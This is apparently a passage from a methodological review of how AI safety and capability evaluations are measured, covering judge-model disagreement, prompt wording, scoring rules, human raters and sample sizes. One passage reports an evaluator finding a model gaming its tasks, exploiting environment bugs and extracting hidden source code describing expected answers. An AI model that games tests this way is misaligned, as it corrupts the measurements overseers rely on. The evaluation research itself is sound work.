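The maximum is only a lower bound on what is possible, because evaluators can only report the best method they tried. Maple and colleagues plot Union Coverage against the number of configurations, which helps to show whether the search has stopped finding new successes. If the curve is still rising at the end, more effort would probably have broken more requests.

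Chance also inflates the highest score among configurations. Suppose nine configurations all have a true success rate of 50%, and evaluators test each on a separate sample of 100 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the best of the nine will score about 57% on average. Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the best configuration on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

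Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, usually try to measure the most a model can do. According to Gringras, Anthropic's policy for managing severe risks from its models includes scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning in such tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use scaffolds in theirs. Gringras did not measure how scaffolds change the results of these tests, because the experiment might have revealed new ways to attack. The effects of scaffolds on bias and sycophancy scores are a poor guide to their effects on dangerous-capability scores, since a scaffold that drops answer options from a quiz may greatly help a model with a long technical task. A laboratory that reports a low score for a dangerous capability should therefore say which methods it tried, how many attempts each one had, and whether the score was still rising when testing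 stopped.

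## Measuring the effect of the graders

Evaluators can save a system's responses and grade them again in a different way. The items, system and elicitation method stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the grading. Evaluators can vary the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the rule that turns verdicts into a score and, when people do the grading, the pool of raters.

### Three judges on 141 responses

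Messing ran such an experiment on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Messing sent three prompts from each of its 12 hazard categories to four systems, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Of the 144 responses, 141 were usable. The three judges in the crossed design described earlier were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives each source's share of the variance of the average score.

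| Source | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Some judges are stricter overall |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Some responses are worse than others |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | Judges disagree about which responses are unsafe |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | A new wording affects some judges differently from others |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% | A new wording shifts all judges in the same direction |

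The three terms that involve judges add up to the 73% mentioned earlier. When Messing left out each judge in turn, this total stayed between 68% and 83%, and the item–judge interaction remained among the largest terms.

These shares depend largely on a few borderline responses, even though the judges gave 50,760 verdicts. On average, the judges rated 94% of the 141 responses safe, and nearly all their disagreement concerned the other eight or nine. A different sample of borderline cases could produce noticeably different shares.

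The panel mixed stronger and weaker models, so the weaker ones might have caused the disagreement. To test this, Messing had nine judges grade 24 of the items, in three panels. The item–judge interaction accounted for 24% of the variance in single scores with the original panel, 28% with three open-weight models, and 61% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Using only strong judges therefore did not make the disagreement go away. Messing goes further and concludes that the most capable judges disagree more. That may be true, but a share also rises when the other components shrink, and the share from items fell from 50% to 17% in the same comparison.

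Messing used general-purpose models as judges, while AILuminate has its own ensemble of graders, so the shares do not describe the benchmark's published grades. The experiment also had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. MLCommons paid Messing a salary for the work, and Messing also discloses investments in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. The main recommendation, to average over several judges, favours what MLCommons already does, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, the size of the judge effect is consistent with the gaps between judges that Beyer and colleagues found in a much larger dataset.

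### Twelve wordings for one judge

In Zhang's main analysis, six target models answered each of the 400 HarmBench behaviours once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer with all 12 judge prompts. The last column of the table covers only prompts with the same structure and framing, so it isolates the effect of rewording.

| Target model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Range over 12 prompts | Largest range from rewording alone |
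|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 pp | 20.1 pp |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 pp | 14.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 pp | 13.9 pp |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 pp | 10.7 pp |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 pp | 3.6 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 pp | 2.1 pp |

The 20.1 pp range for DeepSeek V3 comes from two similar prompts. Both ask for a claim-by-claim check, but one introduces the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" and the other as "a seasoned content safety specialist". On the same 400 answers, the first prompt gave a harmful rate of 13.3% and the second gave 33.3%.

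The choice among supposedly equivalent wordings affected the harmful rate more than structure or persona, the two factors Zhang had designed the experiment around. Averaged over all six models, the harmful rate was 8.4% with the v2 wordings, 11.0% with v1 and 17.0% with v3. It was 13.6% for overall assessments and 10.7% for claim-by-claim checks. Prompts without an expert persona gave 12.9%, compared with 11.4% for prompts with one.

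The order of the models changed much less than their rates. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order under two prompts minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, so switching prompts reversed fewer than one of the 15 pairs on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt. A stricter wording raised most models' rates together, which matters much more for a fixed safety threshold than for a ranking.

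The order of models with similar rates depended on the prompt. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet under one claim-by-claim prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under one overall-assessment prompt (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang redrew the set of behaviours 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 prompts ranked a pair of models differently. This happened for GLM-5 and Sonnet in 83.6% of the redrawn sets, for Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, and for GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%. With 12 prompts, at least two will almost always disagree about two nearly equal models, so these percentages are not the chance that any one ranking is wrong. Sonnet also graded its own answers, so its position would need checking with another judge.

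Most of the variation in the harmful rate came from copyright behaviours, such as requests to reproduce protected text. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 pp across the 12 prompts, compared with 5.4 pp for misinformation, the next most sensitive category. Copyright makes up a quarter of the behaviours, so it alone could change the overall rate by about 10 pp. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, varied by about 12 pp. This calculation is rough because Zhang's category averages imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, while the rates for the six models average 12.2%.

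Zhang suggests that copyright answers are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm probably contributes too. All 12 prompts ask whether the response gives specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour. That test suits a request for malware but is hard to apply to a request for song lyrics.

At the other extreme, harassment behaviours had a range of zero because the judge found no harmful answers to any of the 25 behaviours under any prompt. This shows that the six models refused or answered harmlessly, but gives almost no information about how the judge would treat a borderline case of harassment.

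Zhang excluded the unreadable verdicts, about 4.6% of the total. The paper includes a check meant to show that this made little difference, but the ranges in that check match those in the confounded three-judge supplement, not those in the main analysis. For example, GLM-5's range is 6.4 pp in the check and 18.6 pp in the main results. The unreadable verdicts are too few to explain a 20-point range, though they could matter for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2.

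### Why the two studies seem to disagree about wording

Prompt wording accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance in Messing's experiment, yet it moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by 24 points in Zhang's. As with Gringras's scaffolds, part of the contrast arises because the share of variance depends on whether it is calculated for single verdicts or for averages. DeepSeek V3's 12 rates have an average of 26% and a standard deviation of 8.8 pp. A single pass/fail verdict with that average has a variance of 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19, and the differences between prompts make up about 4% of it. For an average over 400 behaviours graded with one prompt, they make up about 94%.

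Messing's figure also refers to an average over five prompts and three judges, and it covers only the shift that all judges have in common. The different effects of wording on different judges are in the prompt–judge interaction. Its share is 12.4% after averaging over 5 × 3 = 15 combinations, so with one prompt and one judge its contribution would be 15 times larger. The judge term would be only three times larger, and the item term would not change:

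- Prompt × judge: 12.4 × 15 = 186
- Judge: 43.8 × 3 = 131
- Item × judge: 16.7 × 3 = 50
- Items: 20.8

On this scale, the common effect of wording is still below 2.5. But an evaluator who uses one judge, as Zhang did, gets the common effect and the interaction combined. If that judge is fixed, its strictness no longer counts as error, and wording would account for well over half of the remaining variance. Messing's data are therefore consistent with Zhang's finding that wording can have a large effect on a single judge. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five prompts and three judges.

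The experiments also differed in their responses, prompts and judges. Messing's responses were 94% safe, while a quarter of HarmBench concerns copyright. Messing used a benchmark instruction and Claude Haiku's paraphrases of it as prompts, and the judges replied with a single letter or number. Zhang's prompts were written independently of one another, and the judges were told to give a reason with each verdict. Messing's panel did not include Sonnet 4.6.

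A crossed experiment could separate these explanations. Evaluators could grade Messing's 141 responses and 400 of Zhang's, using both sets of prompts with each of Messing's three judges and Sonnet 4.6. With 541 responses, 17 prompts and four judges, this would take about 37,000 verdicts, fewer than Messing collected. If both sets of prompts change the HarmBench rates and neither changes the AILuminate rates, the items are responsible. If only Zhang's prompts have a large effect, on both sets of responses, the prompts are responsible. If the prompts have a large effect only with Sonnet, the judge is responsible. All 17 prompts would need to use the same definition of harm, so that the effect of wording could be separated from the effect of changing the definition.

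### When the scoring rule decides the result

A scoring rule determines what counts as a success, a failure or no result, so evaluators who agree about what happened in each attempt can still report different scores. Suppose a system attempts 20 tasks, solves 10, fails 5 and cheats on 5. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if cheating counts as success, and 67% if the evaluators discard those attempts.

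METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, met this problem in June 2026 while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

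| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved without cheating, though it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model can get its work accepted by any means. Discarding the attempts may leave a set that is unusually easy, because a model probably cheats more on tasks it finds difficult. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

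METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also says that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the effect of the scoring rule depends on the elicitation method. The 95% intervals do not account for the choice of either. A reader who saw only the estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, could not tell that another defensible scoring rule gives 71 hours.

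The form of the verdict also affects how much variance comes from the judges. In a test of political leanings, Messing had the same three judges either rate each answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. Terms involving the judge made up about 15% of the variance in single scores with ratings and about 50% with choices. When choosing, Claude Haiku picked the first answer in 5 to 15% of pairs, GPT-4o in 22 to 34% and Gemini in 55 to 71%, depending on the settings. The overall average of 34% is a poor description of both Haiku and Gemini, and a wider error bar would not fix that. The cause was partly a preference for whichever answer came second, which the judges chose about 81% of the time in a pilot and still 66% of the time after Messing had balanced the order. The two formats also posed the question differently, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the scoring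 rule.

### Grading methods compared with expert grades

Messing's and Zhang's safety experiments show that graders disagree, but a comparison with expert grades is necessary to find out which way of grading is more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, made this comparison at RAND, a US policy research organisation. They used four sets of expert-graded responses: school essays, two kinds of biology task, and HarmBench. Five language models served as judges, with five grading methods:

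- Single rubric: one prompt contains the complete grading instructions.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric.
- List of items: the judge works through the rubric as a list of points.
- Criteria decomposition: the judge scores many small criteria, and software combines the scores.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for a prompt that performs well on practice examples.

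Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's as a share of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, an average difference of two points is an error of 20%. The single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. Criteria decomposition did consistently worse than simpler methods. Metaprompting and DSPy often added noise or fitted the practice examples too closely. Working through a list may help with small models or very long rubrics, but it had no consistent advantage.

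The baselines were not especially strong. The baseline on HarmBench was Prometheus, a model trained for grading, and the baseline on one of the biology tasks was GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family. Some of the 9 to 25 percentage point improvement over them may come from better judge models rather than the rubric. The ranking of the five methods is more useful than the size of the improvement to someone who has already chosen a judge.

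*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), a study of judges on a general chatbot benchmark, offers a possible reason why splitting a rubric into parts makes grading worse. Judges gave almost interchangeable scores on supposedly separate criteria, with correlations above 0.93 for most of them. If a judge forms one general impression and repeats it for every criterion, adding criteria provides little information. For one judge, the scores on individual criteria explained less than 10% of the variance in its overall verdicts, so a detailed rubric does not guarantee that the verdict follows from it.

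The RAND result does not settle whether Zhang's claim-by-claim prompts are less accurate than the overall assessments, because Dev and colleagues split the rubric rather than the response.

They also ran a small pilot comparing judges with people who had no special expertise, using essays and biology questions but not HarmBench. The best single-rubric judge matched or outperformed these people at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is stronger evidence for replacing untrained graders in similar tasks than for replacing experts in safety tests.

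### Disagreement and carelessness among human raters

Human labels vary for two reasons. Raters may draw the line in different places, for instance over whether a joke about religion is offensive, or they may click without reading. Careless clicking is noise, but differences in judgment are part of what the evaluators are measuring if the question is how the public would see a response.

If six raters call a response safe and four call it unsafe, evaluators can't tell from that item alone whether the four share a view or were careless. To find out, they need persistent rater identities, meaning an anonymous code for each rater that links all of that person's ratings. A rater who flags nearly every joke about religion and little else, and gives the same ratings when some items are repeated, has a consistent view. If another rater's flags bear no relation to the content and change when items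 are repeated, that rater was probably careless.

Evaluators can exclude careless raters with a rule they set in advance, such as a minimum consistency on repeated items. Excluding raters because they often disagree with the majority would remove minority views along with mistakes, and the remaining labels would look more reliable than they are.

Many datasets then discard the disagreement by keeping only the most common label. Korn and Welty point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that two items can receive the same majority label even if raters disagreed on one and agreed on the other. A model that treats the two items alike will appear perfect when scored against the majority labels.

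### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed number of ratings, evaluators can have many items rated by a few people each, or fewer items rated by many. Korn and Welty studied this choice by simulation, starting from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. They simulated ratings for two models, one made slightly worse than the other, and checked whether a significance test detected the difference. They varied the size of the study from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

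They found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and that reliable results often needed more than ten. The best way to split ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. Adding items was generally better for comparing a model with the majority vote, while adding raters was better for comparing it with the full range of opinions. With a suitable split, about 1,000 ratings could be enough.

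These simulations treated each person's ratings as independent of one another, but a strict rater is strict on every item. Suppose raters' unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 10 pp. If 1,000 different people give one rating each, their differences in strictness contribute 10 / √1,000, or 0.3 pp, to the standard error. If five people each rate the same 200 items, there are still 1,000 ratings, but the contribution is 10 / √5, or 4.5 pp, and adding more items would not reduce it.

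Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took this into account. They used three datasets with persistent identities:

- DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people.
- Toxicity: 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same people rating each batch of 20 comments.
- D3code: 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people from 21 countries.

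The researchers repeatedly resampled these ratings to simulate repeating a study. One procedure chose raters separately for each item, as if no one had rated more than one item. The others kept the same raters across all items in DICES, or across a batch of items in Toxicity. One simulated model reproduced the human ratings, and the researchers made the other worse by randomly altering a share of its ratings. The table shows the smallest number of ratings that detected the difference between the models when that share was 30%, with the most effective split.

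| Data and sampling | Agreement with the majority vote | Distance from the full range of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, raters chosen per item | 5,000 (125 items × 40 raters) | 1,000 (25 × 40) |
| DICES, same raters throughout | 5,000 (125 × 40) | 1,000 (10 × 100) |
| Toxicity, raters chosen per item | 500 (500 × 1) | 500 (about 56 × 9) |
| Toxicity, same raters per batch | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (50 × 20) |
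| D3code, raters chosen per item | 10,000 (100 × 100) | 1,000 (10 × 100) |

Ignoring identities made results look more certain than they were. On Toxicity, keeping raters together raised the number of ratings needed for the majority-vote comparison from 500 to 2,500. The study tried only nine budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. On DICES the required budget stayed the same, but the evidence at that budget was weaker, with a p-value of 0.045 instead of 0.019. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

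The results only partly support Korn and Welty's advice about majority votes. One rater per item was indeed best on Toxicity, but the best splits on DICES and D3code used 40 and 100 raters per item. Closely divided opinions could explain these higher numbers, because a majority among three people would then often differ from the majority among a hundred. A pilot with ten or more raters on a few dozen items would show how divided opinions are before the evaluators choose a split.

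In the table, a few items were enough to reveal the simulated flaw because it affected randomly chosen ratings on every item. This does not show that ten items can be enough for a safety test, because real systems often fail only on particular kinds of request. Ten items would probably miss such a weakness, however many people rated them. Altering 30% of the ratings also creates a large difference, and a smaller one would take more data to detect.

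### Checking a judge against human labels

Evaluators check how accurate a judge is by comparing its verdicts with careful human labels. The percentage of verdicts that match is a poor summary when unsafe responses are rare. The table shows results for three invented judges on 1,000 responses, 50 of which human raters consider unsafe.

| | Unsafe responses found | False alarms | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Reported unsafe rate |
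|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Judge B | 40 of 50 | 38 | 95.2% | 0.60 | 7.8% |
| Judge C | 26 of 50 | 24 | 95.2% | 0.49 | 5.0% |

Judge A never flags anything and still agrees with the human raters 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Judge A's kappa is 0, but among the other judges, the one with the highest kappa is not the best for every purpose. Judge C misses nearly half of the unsafe responses, yet it reports exactly the right rate of unsafe responses because its misses and false alarms cancel out. They would no longer cancel on a system with more unsafe responses, so evaluators should report misses and false alarms separately.

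A useful check has several steps:

1. Sample responses from every system and elicitation method in the comparison, including responses that the judge passed as safe.
2. Have several people label each one without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the system.
3. Estimate the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate for each system.
4. Use these to correct the reported rate, and include their uncertainty in the error bar.

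The correction is:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The strict judge in the first section flagged 8.8% of responses. It caught every unsafe response and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, so the corrected rate is (8.8 − 4) / (100 − 4) = 5%, which matches the human figure. However, if the 4% comes from 200 harmless responses, its standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The corrected rate then has an interval of roughly 2.3% to 7.7%, even if the judge has graded a million responses. Beyond a certain point, more human labels improve the result more than further automated grading.

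Measuring how many unsafe responses a judge misses takes a particularly large number of human ratings. Suppose a judge passes 9,200 responses as safe, and human raters find two unsafe ones in a random sample of 200 of them. The best estimate is that the judge missed 92 unsafe responses, but the 95% interval runs from about 11 to about 330.

Disagreement between judges can help evaluators decide which responses people should read first. In a test on 50 responses about state institutions, Messing compared three judges with nine human raters. The judges matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where verdicts varied least between judges, prompts and temperatures, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 17 responses. People still need to read a random sample of the undisputed responses, because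 all the judges may make the same mistake.

A judge that agrees with people on average may still be unstable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests stability first. It varies the judge's prompt with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms, and fits a statistical model that separates the quality of each response from the effect of the prompt. This model is similar to the ordered model for graders in *Skewed Score*, but it also estimates how sharply each version of the prompt separates good responses from bad ones.

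A judge passes the first stage if at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences between responses rather than estimation error, and if the spread of quality among responses with the same score varies by less than 10% between versions of the prompt. Choi and colleagues compare a judge with human raters only after it passes, checking whether it separates good from bad responses as widely as people do and whether it is more lenient or strict overall. Their tests covered summaries, conversations, general helpfulness and images, so the thresholds are untested for safety verdicts.

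They left out full rewordings like Zhang's because they regard a substantially rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. That is reasonable for a benchmark that publishes one prompt and always uses it. It is less helpful for comparing results from two laboratories that each wrote their own prompt, because the difference between the prompts is then part of the error. In both cases, a validation study supports only the exact prompt it used.

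A judge's good validation result may not carry over to other systems either. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changing only the style of a system's responses could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. A new model often writes in a different style from its predecessor, so if evaluators validated the judge on the older model, the new one could appear safer only because the judge misses more of its harmful responses.

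A judge can agree closely with human labels and still be wrong, because the raters can make the same mistakes. For example, raters without training in chemistry and a language-model judge may all label confident, technical-sounding instructions for making a dangerous substance as harmful, even though the method would not work. They may also all pass a response that looks vague but contains the one detail a specialist would need. Adding more lay raters would make their shared verdict more precise but would not correct it. For responses like these, evaluators need labels from people who can tell whether the instructions would work.

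## Deciding how many items are needed

The number of items an evaluation needs depends on the claim it has to support. A hundred items give a rough estimate of the unsafe rate, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Miller adapted the standard sample-size calculations to language models in 2024. Later researchers have examined small samples, repeated answers and scores from a judge.

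### What more items buy

Each row of this table has four times as many items as the row above it, which halves the standard error. The unsafe rate is 20% in every row.

| Items | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.2 pp | 4% to 36% |
| 96 | 4.1 pp | 12% to 28% |
| 384 | 2.0 pp | 16% to 24% |
| 1,536 | 1.0 pp | 18% to 22% |

To plan a test, evaluators can choose the margin h they want on either side of the estimate and solve for the number of items:

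n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / h²

For a margin of 3 percentage points around a rate of 20%, this gives 683 items. If the evaluators can't estimate the rate in advance, they can use the worst case of 50%, which gives about 1,070 items.

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this works with few items by simulating 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 items with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that most statistics software includes. If 5 of 24 responses are unsafe, the usual interval runs from 5% to 37% and the Wilson interval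 from 9% to 40%.

### No failures in 300 items

The usual formula fails completely when a test finds no unsafe responses. The estimated rate is 0%, the standard error is zero, and the interval has no width. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

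p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system shows no failures on 300 items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of items. Doctors face the same problem with complications that they have not yet seen in any patient. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. The formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives 299 trials without a failure for a limit of 1%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test 22% of the time.

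The required number rises quickly as the limit falls, and a single failure raises it by more than half:

| Upper limit to be shown | Items needed with no failures | Items needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Evaluators should decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan for 299 items with no failures, find one failure and then extend the test to 473 items, which allows one. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

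The limit covers only failures that the grader would notice. If the grader catches two thirds of unsafe responses, a limit of 1% on flagged responses means a limit of about 1.5% on unsafe ones. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, not to an attacker's search for the request most likely to work. Even a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 100 unsafe responses in 10,000 similar requests.

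Testing two safeguards separately does not reduce the total number of tests needed. Suppose a filter and the model behind it each pass 300 tests without a failure. Multiplying the two limits gives a combined failure rate below 0.01% only if the safeguards fail independently, and a request in an unusual language might defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, describes a bound from 2020 that does not assume independence. In this example, the bound is 3 / 600, or 0.5%, the same as for 600 tests of the complete system without a failure.

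### Related items count for less

The calculations so far assume independent items, but a safety dataset may contain ten paraphrases of one request, or twenty questions about the same chemical. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so each additional item provides less new information than an independent one would.

For groups of m items, with a correlation ρ between the scores of two items in the same group, the number of independent items that would give the same precision is:

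effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 items in 30 groups of ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the effective number of items is 300 / 5.5, or 55. At an unsafe rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.4 pp instead of 2.3 pp. Doubling the paraphrases in each group to 20 would raise the effective number only to 57, while doubling the number of groups to 60 would raise it to 109. If all the paraphrases of a request always produced the same result, 300 items without a failure would count as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

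Miller estimates the effect directly from the scores. For every pair of items in the same group, the method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall mean, then adds these products to the ordinary variance. The resulting clustered standard error is larger when a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three tests of general ability. The last column shows the results converted into effective numbers.

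| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (exam questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its results are only as precise as those from a much smaller set of independent questions. The clustered formula is reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it still produced intervals that were too narrow on small datasets, and a Bayesian model that included the groups did better.

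### New items or repeated answers

Evaluators can spend additional calls on new items or on more answers to the same items. Let V_items be the variance between items in the chance of an unsafe response, and V_answers the average variance between answers to the same item. With n items and K answers to each:

- Variance for a claim about comparable items = V_items / n + V_answers / (n × K)
- Variance for a claim about these items only = V_answers / (n × K)

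In the earlier example of chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, V_items is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. The table compares two ways to use 600 calls:

| Design | Standard error, these items only | Standard error, comparable items |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, one answer each | 1.7 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 100 items, six answers each | 1.7 pp | 3.3 pp |

For a given number of calls, new items are at least as good as repeats for both kinds of claim. Repeats make sense when the evaluators have run out of items, or when a good item costs much more than another answer. In Miller's version of this example, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

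Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but it does not replace repeated sampling. Miller considers a true/false test in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. The variance between repeated answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one sampled answer per question, and repeats can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75%. Where the answer is a single word or letter, reading the model's probability for it removes the variance between repeated answers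 without changing the temperature.

Each repeat also has to be a fresh response. Anand (2026) initially found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that judges repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, because the software that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier replies and returned exact copies in 99.8% of cases.

### How many items a comparison needs

Miller's sample-size formula is for two systems that answer the same items, so that much of the variation in difficulty cancels:

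n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + V_A / K_A + V_B / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and D is the variance between items in the true difference between the systems. V_A and V_B are the variances between repeated answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

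Detecting a difference of 3 pp takes 969 questions if D = 1/9 and there is no answer noise, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. It takes about 3,900 questions, with one answer per question, if the answers vary as in the example above. On a test with only 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 13 pp to about 7.5 pp.

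Safety comparisons often involve low rates. Suppose system A is unsafe on 5% of items and system B on 3%, including 2% where both are unsafe. They disagree on 4% of items (3% where only A is unsafe and 1% where only B is). The variance of the difference is 0.04 − 0.02², or 0.0396, so detecting the 2-percentage-point gap takes about 780 shared items. Using separate items for each system would take about 1,500 per system. A public dataset of 100 to 500 harmful prompts is too small in either case.

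Wang (2025) measured these sources of noise on real tests in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using millions of recorded answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and variation between answers to the same question "prediction noise". When models were compared on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

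Wang illustrates the consequences with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two models that solve about half of them, a difference has to be this large to be statistically significant:

| Analysis | Significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 11 pp |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 8 pp |
| Question-by-question comparison, one answer | 8 pp |
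| Question-by-question comparison, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 pp |

Repeats are so effective here because HumanEval has a fixed list of questions, and comparing the models question by question has already removed most of the data noise. New questions would reduce the error at least as much per call, but someone would have to write them.

The balance between prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) and data noise (variation from the choice of questions) depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although the total was about the same. Wang studied only tests with correct answers and did not adjust for related questions. A system that refuses the same requests every time has little prediction noise for repeats to reduce, so safety evaluators should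 measure the balance in a pilot before running them.

### When more items stop helping

More items don't reduce an error that all of them share. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Three judges scored the matches using five prompts each. In a simulation, Messing repeatedly picked one combination of judge and prompt, calculated the usual 95% interval, and checked whether it contained the average over all 15 combinations. The intervals contained that average about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

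By a rough calculation, a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points between combinations of judge and prompt would explain the drop in coverage to 78%. With 10,000 matches, the same spread would reduce coverage to about 50%.

MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, has an answer key, so there is no judge to add such an error. In Messing's analysis, differences between items within subject categories accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, and differences between categories for another 7.7%. Messing then compared three ways to spend a budget of calls on a pool of 200 questions:

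- ask each question three times with one prompt;
- ask as many questions as possible once, with one prompt;
- use variance estimates from a 30-question pilot to decide what to add next.

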